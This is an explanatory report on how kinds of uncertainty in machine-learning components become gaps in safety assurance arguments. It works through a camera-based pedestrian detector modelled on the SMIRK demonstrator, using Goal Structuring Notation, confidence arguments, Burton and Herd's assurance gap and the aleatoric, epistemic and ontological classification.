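# Kinds of uncertainty in machine-learning components and how they become gaps in assurance arguments

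## Assurance arguments and what counts as a gap in them

An assurance argument is a reviewable chain of claims, reasoning, evidence and assumptions, meant to justify confidence that a system has some property, usually safety. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written such arguments for decades. Engineers now write them for systems that contain machine learning, such as cars that brake for pedestrians or software that reads medical scans. These arguments are harder to make because much about a learned component stays unknown even after careful testing. Researchers have classified this uncertainty in several ways, but a reviewer deciding whether a car may go on the road needs to know which step of the argument is weak and how, in enough detail to judge how much the weakness matters. Linking a kind of uncertainty to a specific weakness takes some work and may not always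 be possible.

### A detector and its roads

A machine-learning component of a system gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) counts both the learned model and the computer that runs it as the component. Most such components in safety-related systems are built by supervised learning. Developers start with pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where each x might be a camera image and each y a label marking the pedestrians in it. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), developers assume that some unknown function f produced the labels, and training searches for a function h that approximates f. Safety depends on how h behaves on images outside the training set, but nobody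 has f written down to check h against. Much of the difficulty arises because the data set stands in for the detailed specification that ordinary software would have.

The running example is a camera-based pedestrian detector in a car's emergency braking system. It is based on SMIRK, a demonstrator that *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents with a complete safety case, which is an assurance argument about safety plus its evidence. In SMIRK, a radar detects an object ahead. If the car would hit the object in less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If a detected pedestrian passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

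This can go wrong in two ways. The detector may miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. Or the car may brake for a "ghost", which Borg and colleagues judged the driver would have no chance to counteract.

SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and its makers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. The running example keeps SMIRK's requirements but puts the detector in a real car and tests it on photographs labelled by people.

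The roads matter as much as the detector does. An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. The definition in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) comes from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, and covers limits on weather, geography and time of day as well as features that the road or traffic must have or must lack. Borg and colleagues chose a deliberately tiny domain for SMIRK:

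- single-lane asphalt roads in open country, with clear lane markings and a gravel shoulder;
- a top speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic;
- at most one pedestrian, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h;
- clear daytime weather, the sun overhead, and no dirt on the sensors.

Even this narrow domain produced a large safety case. Narrowing the domain reduces what engineers have to show about the detector, but guidance from the University of York also calls for a demonstration that the vehicle detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to the driver.

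### Writing the argument down

Engineers often draw assurance arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical method developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its reference document, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), defines an argument as "a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim". Each claim is called a goal and drawn as a rectangle. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how narrower claims support a broader one. A solution, drawn as a circle, points to a piece of evidence. A context element fixes the scope of a claim or explains its terms. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by", and those with hollow heads mean "in the context of".

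Here is a small argument for the pedestrian detector. The 7% limit in it comes from SMIRK and applies to objects less than four seconds from a collision.

| Label | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | In its operational design domain, the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m |
| C1 | Context for G1 | Description of the operational design domain |
| S1 | Strategy for G1 | Argument from results on test photographs that sample the domain |
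| G2 | Goal under S1 | On the test photographs, the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m |
| Sn1 | Solution for G2 | Test report |

G1 is the claim people care about. G2 is needed because the notation does not allow a strategy to link directly to evidence; a narrower claim has to come between them. This rule separates the detector's record on a set of photographs from its record on the road, two things people often confuse.

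Drawing the diagram does not make G1 true, because, as the working group states, the notation only documents what somebody asserts. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recalls a case that shows the danger of forgetting this, the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case contained many errors, had missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect support for that conclusion and ignore other evidence.

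### Two arguments instead of one

A reviewer might distrust the test report because the testers may have run an old version of the detector by mistake, the photographs may have left out something that the requirement covers, or somebody may have corrupted the results between collection and analysis. These are good questions about the test evidence rather than about a car hitting a person.

Engineers used to answer such questions inside the same argument that dealt with the hazards. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) attributes many of the problems with safety cases to this habit. Engineers usually included anything that could possibly bear on safety, which is almost everything, so the arguments grew long and rambling. The volume of material added "just in case" obscured the need for other, essential material and led reviewers to overlook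 weak spots.

Their remedy was to write two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts that have a direct role in the causal chain leading to a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument, and its claims typically concern test plans, tools and record-keeping. For example, "The detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians" belongs in the safety argument, while "The testers ran the release version" belongs in the confidence argument. Hawkins still recommends the split in 2025, but renames the safety argument the risk argument.

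The two arguments need joints, and Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues found them by looking at what a safety argument takes for granted. Every link in the diagram is an assertion that someone could dispute. They distinguish three types:

- Asserted context. By attaching C1 to G1, the engineers assert that this is the right description of the roads where the car will drive, and that the document itself is free of mistakes.
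- Asserted solution. By attaching Sn1 to G2, they assert that the test report is enough to establish the result on the photographs. The report has to be trustworthy, and it has to be appropriate to the claim. The 2011 paper treats these separately because trustworthiness is generally the easier of the two to argue.
- Asserted inference. By placing G2 under G1, they assert that a good result on the photographs is sufficient reason to expect a good result on the road.

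SMIRK shows how an inference can be weak even when the evidence for it is sound. Borg and colleagues had eight simulated human figures. They used three for development and two for internal tests, and kept three for the final verification: a woman in business dress, a child and a male construction worker. The network had never processed images of those three, so the test is fair. Generalising from three figures to everybody who might cross a country road is a separate step, and the simulator's catalogue was of little help there, since all the children in it were boys.

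A weak inference can also be hard to spot in a numerical argument. The 7% limit applies to single images, and the camera supplies ten a second. A pedestrian missed in one image may be missed again in the next, so a further SMIRK requirement limits repeated misses. In 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector must miss a pedestrian within 80 m no more than once. Meeting the first limit does not guarantee meeting the second. If misses were independent from image to image, a detector with a miss rate of exactly 7% would miss the same pedestrian at least twice in about 4% of runs, four times the 1% allowed. Real misses are likely to cluster because consecutive images look alike, and clustering would change that figure.

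An assurance claim point marks where one of these assertions needs its own justification. On the diagram it is a small black square, with a label that refers to the matching part of the confidence argument. The detector's argument needs three squares: one between G1 and C1, one between G2 and Sn1, and one between G1 and S1 for the inference. The working group advises against putting the inference square below the strategy, because a reader could not tell which part of the support it refers to.

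In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues attach six claim points to an argument hardly bigger than this one. Five are for context: the safety requirements, the operating environment, the model, the development data and the test data. The sixth is for the verification evidence. Needing this much justification for one claim and one set of results suggests that the difficulty with learned components lies largely in justifying the context and evidence. Their argument goes directly from claim to evidence, so it has no separate claim point for the inference from test data to performance on the road. The extra goal in the table adds one.

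### The gap itself

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues define an assurance deficit as any "knowledge gap that prohibits perfect (total) confidence". They accept that every argument has deficits under this definition. The idea is usable because they attach each deficit to an assertion, so a reviewer knows which step of the argument it weakens.

A deficit is missing information, which may turn out to support the claim. One of their examples is a program that nobody has analysed for infinite loops. The claim that it always returns a value may be true, but anyone looking for evidence against it knows to start by checking for infinite loops. Likewise, if no test photograph shows a person pushing a bicycle, the detector may handle such people well or badly.

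*I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) describes deficits as gaps in claims, inference rules or evidence, and criticizes the literature for also using the terms doubts, uncertainties and defeaters (reasons to doubt some part of the argument) inconsistently. Another term, assurance uncertainty, refers to lack of knowledge about whether the argument itself is complete and valid, rather than about the detector.

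At each claim point, the confidence argument has to persuade a sceptical reader that there are grounds for thinking the assertion is probably true, that the engineers have identified the remaining deficits, and that those deficits are too small to cause concern.

For the third, Hawkins and colleagues accept either or both of two reasons: evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or the rest of the argument would hardly suffer if the assertion were false. Their example is an insulin pump whose design document was written in a commercial word processor that might have corrupted it. Nobody has reported such faults, and tests on the finished pump would reveal a mismatch with the design anyway, so the deficit stays on the list but is acceptable to the engineers.

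The second requirement is awkward because no one can prove that a list of unknowns is complete. The 2011 paper requires only a list as complete as is practicable, and it leaves weighing those unknowns to expert judgment. Its method is deliberately qualitative, and it leaves numerical measures of confidence to those who find them useful.

When a deficit is too large to accept, engineers have four options. For the pedestrian detector, they could

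- change the design, say by adding a thermal camera;
- change the operation, by lowering the top speed or narrowing the domain;
- add an independent line of evidence to the safety argument;
- strengthen the confidence argument, for example with more test photographs.

Each costs money, and the effort should reflect the risk that the deficit carries. The 2011 paper also warns that lines of argument that look separate can share a deficit. For example, two test reports might draw on the same batch of photographs.

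In AMLAS, the York guidance on assuring machine learning, Hawkins and colleagues apply this apparatus to a learned component in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces its own piece of argument, and claim points connect the pieces about data and learning to the claim that the model meets its requirements. The whole argument depends on a stated assumption that the wider safety process gave the component the right requirements. If it did not, the deficit is in the safety case for the car, outside the component's argument.

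Paterson and colleagues add that AMLAS is mainly for conventional models such as image classifiers, and not for large language models. The division by stage helps identify who can fix a gap, but it does not measure the size of the gap.

### Recording a deficit

Deficits come from very different sources, so this report describes them all in the same format to make them easier to compare. Each entry has four parts: the assertion that the deficit weakens, what is not known, how far the claim could be wrong, and what would reduce the gap. This is a working format for this report and does not come from a standard, though its questions are borrowed from Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues.

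A deficit is recordable if someone can state it and attach it to a particular assertion, which requires the first two parts. It is assessable if someone can also bound its effect on the claim, or rank that effect against others, which requires the third. These two terms are also specific to this reference. An example of each follows. For the first, suppose the test report covers 2,000 pedestrians, with one photograph each, and the detector missed 100 of them, or 5%.

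| | Assessable: size of the test | Recordable only: completeness of the domain description |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion weakened | The inference from G2 to G1 | The context C1 |
| What is not known | The miss rate over all pedestrians in the domain, of whom the test covers 2,000 | Whether the description lists every condition on these roads that affects the detector |
| How far the claim could be wrong | With 95% confidence the true rate is below about 6%, so the 7% limit holds, provided the photographs are an independent random sample of the domain | No known bound |
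| What would reduce the gap | More photographs; four times as many would roughly halve the margin of error | Road surveys, trial drives and incident reports, any of which may add a condition without showing that the list is complete |

The engineers left the right-hand column blank because it is still a research question how to assure the completeness of an operational design domain, according to Paterson and colleagues.

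A deficit can be assessable without statistics. The word processor in the insulin pump example is assessable because the engineers can give reasons for ranking it low and a reviewer can check them. A number that an expert produces on request, without reasons, is not enough to make a deficit assessable.

The left-hand entry also depends on a condition, and such conditions are easy to forget when people repeat a figure. Ten images of one walker, taken a tenth of a second apart, are far from equivalent to images of ten independent pedestrians, so a test set cut from video would support a much looser bound than 6%. Random sampling is also a problem, because engineers who collect photographs to match the domain description will probably have few or none for an operating condition that the description omits, and the 6% does not cover that condition.

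## Uncertainty in the component and uncertainty in the argument

Suppose engineers test a pedestrian detector on 100,000 pedestrians, picked at random from the roads where the car will drive, and it misses 30,000 of them. With 95% confidence, its true miss rate is between 29.7% and 30.3%. A second detector misses only 50 pedestrians out of 10,000, or 0.5%, but its test photographs came from an old hard drive with no documentation. They may show roads in another country. Some may also have been in the training set, in which case the measured miss rate could be too low because the detector had memorized them.

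The first detector is dangerous, but the argument about it has almost no deficit. The engineers know that it breaks the 7% limit, and they can reject it. The second might work very well on the road, but its argument has a serious deficit because the test report gives a reviewer little reason to expect 0.5% there.

*Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) describes a similar pair of cases with coins. One person has tossed a coin 1,000 times and is satisfied that it is fair. Another is about to toss a coin of unknown bias. Neither knows how the next toss will land, but the first can confidently put the chance of heads at one-half, while the second may reasonably refuse to settle on a figure. Similarly, nobody can say whether the first detector will miss the next pedestrian, but the chance is known to be about 30%.

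### Where the uncertainty comes from

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, sort the uncertainty around a learned component by its source:

- Uncertainty in the environment. Roads are complex, and people on them behave unpredictably. A walker may turn back halfway across.
- Uncertainty of observations. Sensors have limited resolution and a limited field of view, and their signals contain noise. A distant child may fill only a few pixels.
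- Uncertainty in the technical system. The models inside the system may be incomplete or wrong. The network may have learned to look for legs, and so miss people in long coats.

These categories are adapted from Lovell's 1995 taxonomy for human decision-making, which used the world, the evidence and the decision maker. The word "evidence" was dropped because safety engineers already use it for material such as test reports.

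The fourth category, assurance uncertainty, is a lack of knowledge about the argument itself, and it arises from the other three. Burton and Herd write that it may concern the evidence, the reasoning, the choice of overall claim, or whether the argument still holds a year later. They also interpret it as a form of observation uncertainty. The engineers are trying to observe how much uncertainty remains in the detector, and their tests, like cameras, show only part of it.

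The sources of uncertainty build on one another. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give the example of a network that classifies pedestrians with 99% accuracy on benchmark data. How far that figure can be trusted depends on the quality of the data, which nobody can judge without a good description of the roads and the task. Uncertainty about the roads therefore reduces confidence in every figure that depends on that description.

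One way to tell the component's uncertainty from the argument's is to look at what would reduce it. If the engineers find records showing where the second detector's photographs came from, the argument improves but the car drives the same. Adding a thermal camera changes the car itself and can reduce the component's uncertainty. Retraining can reduce the component's uncertainty while increasing the argument's, because the new network may be better than the old one, but the old test report no longer describes it. The deficit in the argument then grows until somebody repeats the tests.

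An argument can also weaken while the detector stays the same, for example if someone discovers that half the test photographs were duplicates. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, an argument is valid if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on factual, objective data. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from the observation that confidence in this validity changes during operation.

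### From a safety contract to the assurance gap

Burton and Herd put the gap into mathematical form. They begin with a safety contract, a condition that the model should satisfy on every input:

for every input i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of possible inputs and M(i) is the model's output for input i. A stands for the assumptions about the operating domain and the rest of the system, and G for the guarantees about the output. For the pedestrian detector, A(i) could hold when i is an image of a pedestrian within 50 m, taken by a clean camera in the operational design domain. G would then hold when the detector finds that pedestrian.

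Burton (2022) warns in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague for G. Engineers must decide which characteristics define a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden a pedestrian can be before the detector is allowed to miss them, and how many errors in a row the car can tolerate.

The arrow in the contract means "if A holds, then G must hold". If A does not hold, the contract requires nothing. If A excludes fog, a detector can satisfy the contract and still miss every person in fog, so the engineers need a separate argument that the car will not drive in fog. *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance* treats the contract as a deduction from assumptions to guarantees, which lets engineers calculate how doubt about the assumptions affects confidence in the guarantees.

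No realistic detector satisfies the contract on every image. Burton and Herd therefore call a system "acceptably safe" when it satisfies the contract often enough:

(sum of w(i) over inputs where A and G both hold) ÷ (sum of w(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC

The weight w(i) is the probability that input i comes up in operation, and the weights over all inputs add up to 1. A failure on a common kind of image therefore counts for more than a failure on a rare one. AC is the acceptance criterion, which would be 93% for a detector allowed to miss 7%. The weights cover only frequency, so engineers have to account for how much harm a failure does when they choose G and AC.

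Nobody knows the weights for real roads. Engineers can only collect samples and calculate an estimated failure rate, which Burton and Herd write as λ:

λ = (number of samples where A holds and G fails) ÷ (number of samples where A holds)

This formula gives every sample the same weight, which can mislead even when every photograph is genuine and every label is correct. Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in open sun and 20% of those in the shade of trees. Only 5% of pedestrians in the test photographs are in shade, compared with 30% on the roads where the car drives.

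| | Share in shade | Calculation | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test photographs | 5% | 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% | 2.9% |
| Roads | 30% | 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% | 7.4% |

The detector passes its test comfortably but exceeds the 7% limit on the road. More photographs in the same proportions would only make the engineers more confident in the 2.9% figure.

There is a further substitution. Often the engineers cannot observe directly whether G holds, so they measure some property P that they believe is related to it. They might check whether the detector draws a box that overlaps the labelled pedestrian by at least half, when what they care about is whether the car gets a usable warning in time. The whole approach rests on an approximate equality:

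(number of samples where A and P hold) ÷ (number of samples where A holds) ≈ (sum of w(i) where A and G hold) ÷ (sum of w(i) where A holds)

The left side is the failure rate the engineers estimated from their measurements, and the right side is the actual failure rate on the road. Burton and Herd locate assurance uncertainty in the "≈", because the engineers do not know the difference between the two rates. Burton and Herd call this the assurance gap.

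A gap arises when the difference is unknown, whatever its size. In the shade example the two rates are 4.5 percentage points apart, but an engineer who knew the share of shade on the roads could do the calculation in the second row and reject the detector, so there would be no gap. The second detector from the hard drive has a gap even if its rate on the road turns out to be exactly 0.5%.

One response is to divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain with low wind in daylight, and estimate failure separately for each. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) do this in *CUBICS*, then combine the estimates with beliefs about how often each situation occurs. They tested the method on a YOLOv12 object detector trained on driving images and found weak spots and shortages of data that a single overall rate had hidden.

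Their measure of uncertainty comes from subjective logic, a calculus that divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncommitted uncertainty. With n observations and the usual setting for a yes-or-no question, the uncertainty is 2 ÷ (n + 2). If the test above contained 2,000 pedestrians, 1,900 in sun and 100 in shade, the uncertainty would be about 0.001 for sun and 0.02 for shade, so the engineers could see that they needed more data from shade. The method depends on how well the situations are divided, because it treats the failure probability within each one as roughly constant. If nobody thought to separate shade from sun, the average would hide the problem in shade.

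### Four levels of doubt about one test result

A confidence interval states only part of what the engineers do not know. A sceptic can question the assumptions behind the interval, then the knowledge behind those assumptions, and so on without end. Burton and Herd call this the "uncertainty escalator", a term from the philosopher Jon Williamson. They structure it using four levels from the economist Sheila Dow.

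The table applies the levels to the test from the previous section, in which the detector missed 100 of 2,000 pedestrians, or 5%.

| Level | What is uncertain | Doubt about the 5% result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the process itself, measured by its variance | If the true rate is 5%, repeated tests would usually give between 80 and 120 misses |
| 2 | How strongly the evidence supports a belief, often expressed as a confidence interval | The true rate is probably between 4% and 6% |
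| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | The 2,000 photographs may not be independent |
| 4 | Whether anyone knows the structure that produces the outcomes | The roads may contain conditions that affect the detector and that nobody has thought of |

The third level goes back to John Maynard Keynes. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, explains that Keynes separated the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it, meaning how much relevant evidence supports it. Two test reports can give the same 5% figure but differ greatly in weight. Weight is hard to compare because people may disagree about which evidence is relevant, and new evidence may reveal previously unnoticed areas of ignorance.

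Within each level, uncertainty can be better or worse. Burton and Herd grade it on a severity scale from Bradley and Drechsler, which depends on how much information is available for the judgement in question:

- certainty, when the answer is known;
- mild uncertainty, when there is enough information for a precise judgement;
- severe uncertainty, when there is enough only for a partial or imprecise one;
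- ignorance, when there is not enough for any judgement.

A precise judgement can still be a probability. The engineers are nearly certain of the first detector's miss rate but mildly uncertain whether the detector will miss the next pedestrian.

At levels 1 and 2, the 5% result leaves only mild uncertainty. The binomial distribution describes the variation from test to test, and the interval of 4% to 6% lies below the 7% limit. Burton points out that a lower target failure rate requires a more exact estimate. Even with no misses, a test needs about 42 independent pedestrians to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 7%, about 3,000 for 0.1%, and about 3 million for one in a million.

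The word "independent" leads to level 3. Suppose a reviewer learns that the 2,000 photographs are video frames of only 200 walkers, ten frames each. The standard correction for such clusters in survey statistics divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per walker and ρ is the correlation between results on the same walker.

| Correlation between frames of one walker | Equivalent number of independent photographs | 95% interval for the miss rate |
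|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 4.1% to 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 364 | 3.2% to 7.7% |
| 1 | 200 | 2.7% to 9.0% |

The count of misses has not changed, but with a correlation of 0.5 the test no longer shows that the detector meets the 7% limit.

The severity of this doubt depends on the records. If the testers logged which walker appears in which frame, the reviewer can estimate the correlation and calculate a new interval. The uncertainty is then mild, and the level 3 doubt has become an ordinary level 2 calculation. If the reviewer knows only that no walker appears in more than ten frames, the uncertainty is severe, because the upper end of the interval lies somewhere between 6% and 9%. If nobody knows how the testers cut the video, the 2,000 frames might show only twenty people, and the reviewer is close to ignorance.

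In the record of deficits, all three versions belong to the inference from the test photographs to the road. The first two can be assessed, because even a rough limit on the error is enough to assess them. Until someone watches the video and counts the walkers, the last can only be recorded.

Level 4 differs in that there may be nothing to count. As Dow explains in her account of Keynes, people who do not know the range of possible outcomes cannot assign a numerical probability to any one of them. Engineers can still rank their knowledge. They can reasonably say that they understand an empty country road at midday better than a city centre at night, but not by how much.

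Bradley and Drechsler give a reason to expect little from widening the level 2 interval to deal with level 4. They argue that uncertainty about what is possible can become uncertainty about what is the case, but only by becoming more severe. An interval wide enough to allow for conditions that nobody has imagined could run from 0% to 100%.

Burton and Herd define a high-confidence argument as one whose assertions involve only mild uncertainty at all four levels. This definition is demanding, and it is a little odd at level 4, because mild uncertainty permits a precise judgement, yet they also say that reliable quantitative statements are no longer possible at that level. For open roads, the definition is closer to an ideal. It makes most sense for a closed setting, such as a fenced factory floor where the engineers chose every object and lamp and so know the structure well.

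### When the detector supplies its own uncertainty

Many detectors give each object they report a score between 0 and 1. The score is an output of the component, but it can seem to be part of the argument too, because engineers often cite such outputs as evidence.

Burton lists the certainty of predictions among the properties that a safety contract can guarantee. If the detector reports a set of objects with a score of 0.8, about 80% of them should be real. Like any other claim about the component, this one needs its own test data, with its own doubts about shade and repeated walkers. A score of 0.8 expresses the component's uncertainty about one image, while doubt about whether 80% of objects with that score are real on the road is assurance uncertainty.

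The scores also cover only the objects the detector reports. They can help with ghosts, but a pedestrian for whom the detector proposes no box gets no score, so even perfectly accurate scores do not determine the miss rate.

In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (2023), Eilers, Burton and colleagues examined a case where the uncertainty output is itself a safety measure. They trained an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task separately, to steer an agent through a simple grid world. The models tend to choose the same action in familiar situations and different actions in unfamiliar ones, so a system could use their disagreement as a signal to switch to a safe fallback.

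The models may also disagree when two actions are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, which makes disagreement a flawed signal of unfamiliarity. Eilers and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the disagreement found in the most similar familiar situation. They treat the estimation method as a way to address technical uncertainty, which they keep separate from assurance uncertainty. For the method to support a safety argument, the engineers still have to show that it picks out unfamiliar situations that raise the risk, and does so early enough for the system to reach a safe state. Models trained on similar data can also make the same mistake without disagreeing.

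The term "uncertainty quantification" adds to the confusion because it can refer to either kind of uncertainty. It often means estimating a model's uncertainty about a single prediction, but *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) uses it for Bayesian techniques that quantify assurance measures, such as a component's reliability. The mathematics may be the same in both cases, but the assurance measures are part of the assurance argument for the component.

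Herd and Burton try to combine the two kinds of uncertainty in one calculation. They express a test result as an opinion in subjective logic, then discount it according to other evidence, such as evidence about the data set or about how well the model's scores match its accuracy. In their experiments, which included traffic-sign recognition, single figures for common metrics tended to overestimate performance.

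Some of these discounts are easier to justify than others. Doubts about the data set are a direct reason to doubt the miss rate measured on it. Poor scores justify a discount only if the argument includes a reason why they affect the miss rate, because a detector that found 95% of the pedestrians in a test did so regardless of the scores it attached to them.

Discounting would change the assessment of the detector with the undocumented hard drive. Its 10,000 photographs give an uncertainty of only 0.0002, because the formula depends on the number of observations and not on their origin. If the engineers set their belief in the photographs at 0.6 and leave the other 0.4 uncommitted, the uncertainty rises to 0.4 and the expected success rate falls from 99.5% to about 80%.

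The new figure is more cautious, but nearly all of the change comes from the 0.6. Burton and Herd had warned that such methods need reliable initial confidence values, and that those values are themselves uncertain and subjective. A delivery note showing that 6,000 of the photographs came from the right roads would give the engineers a reason for the 0.6. They could also count the misses on those 6,000 alone.

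## Aleatoric, epistemic and ontological uncertainty

The best-known classification divides uncertainty by whether more information would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, which many engineers call "aleatory", is the randomness that remains once a model and its inputs are fixed. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce. Some safety engineers add ontological uncertainty, which is ignorance of something relevant that the model does not represent.

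Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the first two kinds with an example. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give a 50% chance to a tossed coin landing on heads, and also to the Swahili word *kichwa* meaning "head" rather than "tail". The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it, while the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because the result of the toss can't be looked up.

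Both kinds affect the pedestrian detector. A few dark pixels at the roadside may come from a distant child or from a fence post. If both produce the same image, no detector that sees only that image can tell them apart, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Engineers who have tested the detector on only 200 pedestrians also have epistemic uncertainty about its miss rate, which a larger test would reduce.

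### From earthquakes to machine learning

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to an older debate about probability. An aleatoric probability was a stable frequency, such as how often a die shows six, and an epistemic one was a degree of belief. Risk analysts later used the words for two kinds of uncertainty in their models, and machine-learning researchers adopted them.

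The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews a committee's advice to keep aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty strictly separate when estimating the chance of strong earthquake shaking at a site. The review panel doubted that analysts could do this. Analysts who know little about the faults under a site in the eastern United States can treat earthquakes as random events spread evenly over the region, or they can model individual faults whose number, position and stress they don't know. The two models give about the same average hazard and total uncertainty, but far more of the uncertainty is epistemic in the second, because it contains many quantities that the analysts don't know.

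Counting deficits can mislead, because a team that models its roads in detail could list many more epistemic uncertainties than a team that treats the roads as random, even if their cars are equally safe.

In the classic discussion, *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The same uncertainty may therefore be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another. They still find the distinction useful within a model because it shows which uncertainties further work could reduce.

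Hüllermeier and Waegeman list four things that must stay fixed for the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to be clear in machine learning: the inputs, the possible outputs, the set of functions available to the learner, and the probability distribution that produces the data. Adding a second input can move that line. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate completely on two, which removes aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty tends to rise at the same time, because the larger model needs more data.

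For some decisions, the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty doesn't matter. The earthquake panel pointed out that a rational person should bet the same way just before a coin toss, when the uncertainty is aleatoric, as just after it, when the coin has landed out of sight and the uncertainty is epistemic. The distinction matters more if the estimate may change later. If new findings raise the estimated hazard, a building's owner may face an expensive retrofit and a carmaker may face a recall.

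Another reason, from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, is that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another. For example, suppose the engineers think their detector misses either 1% or 9% of pedestrians, with equal probability. The average miss rate is 5%, the same as for a detector known to miss 5%.

| | Miss rate known to be 5% | Miss rate either 1% or 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing one pedestrian | 5% | 5% |
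| Chance of missing two unrelated pedestrians | 0.25% | 0.41% |
| Misses among 1,000 pedestrians | About 50 | About 10 or about 90 |
| Chance that the detector breaks the 7% limit | 0% | 50% |

Every car in the fleet has the same detector, so the detectors will all be good or all be bad. Reporting only the average of 5% in the argument hides this.

### Two planets and a third

Two Bosch engineers, Gansch and Adee (2020), give ontological uncertainty a large role in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*. They treat uncertainty as a mismatch between a system and the developers' model of it, and explain it with an imaginary universe that contains only two planets.

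Each planet's mass is perfectly evenly distributed, so a modeller can treat the planet as a point. One model uses Newton's laws to calculate where the planets will be at any time, given their starting positions and speeds. The other uses many recorded observations of the planets' positions, instead of the laws of motion, to give the probability of finding a planet in any region of space.

| Kind | Definition in Gansch and Adee | Example |
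|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Randomness of a process as the model represents it | In the second model, where a planet is at a given moment |
| Epistemic | Known lack of knowledge about the model, or inexact translation of the system into it | In the first model, the effect of uneven mass if the planets are lumpy; in the second, the error in probabilities estimated from a limited number of observations |
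| Ontological | Complete ignorance, in the model, of a relevant aspect of the system | In both models, a third planet that nobody suspects and that pulls the other two off course |

The example also illustrates the 2009 point about models, because the same planet's position is predictable in the first model and random in the second.

The line between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is less clear, as Gansch and Adee acknowledge. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty concerns its correctness. They also suggest looking at how surprised people are by new behaviour. By that test, uncertainty about lumpy planets is epistemic only for someone who has considered that planets might be lumpy. They propose measuring surprise formally with conditional entropy, which is how much remains unknown about the system given the model.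 But calculating it requires probabilities for everything the system might do, and nobody has those for behaviour they haven't imagined.

Their second example is closer to the pedestrian detector. A camera system sorts objects into cars and pedestrians. The engineers assume that 60% of the objects it meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. When the object is a pedestrian, they give these probabilities for the output:

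- 0.9 for "pedestrian";
- 0.005 for "car";
- 0.045 for no detection;
- 0.05 for "car or pedestrian".

The classifier never gives the last answer. The engineers cannot divide 0.05 of the probability between the other two answers, and this 0.05 represents their epistemic uncertainty. The system therefore fails to recognise between 5% and 10% of pedestrians. If these figures were real, nobody could say whether the system met a 7% limit, and the engineers would have an assessable deficit.

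The 10% for "something else" represents ontological uncertainty, and it is harder to defend. Engineers could drive around and count deer, trailers and fallen branches, but each object they counted would become something they knew about, so the 10% is a placeholder value for objects that nobody has thought of.

### Prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting

Gansch and Adee list four means of dealing with uncertainty, modelled on an established scheme for dealing with faults in computer systems:

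- Prevention keeps uncertainty out, for instance with a simple design or a narrow operational design domain. SMIRK's empty country road is an extreme case.
- Removal reduces uncertainty through safety analysis during development, or through observation of the cars in use.
- Tolerance lets the system work despite uncertainty, with overlapping sensors or with components that detect when they are uncertain.
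- Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty is left and how much will turn up later, to support the decision to release the product.

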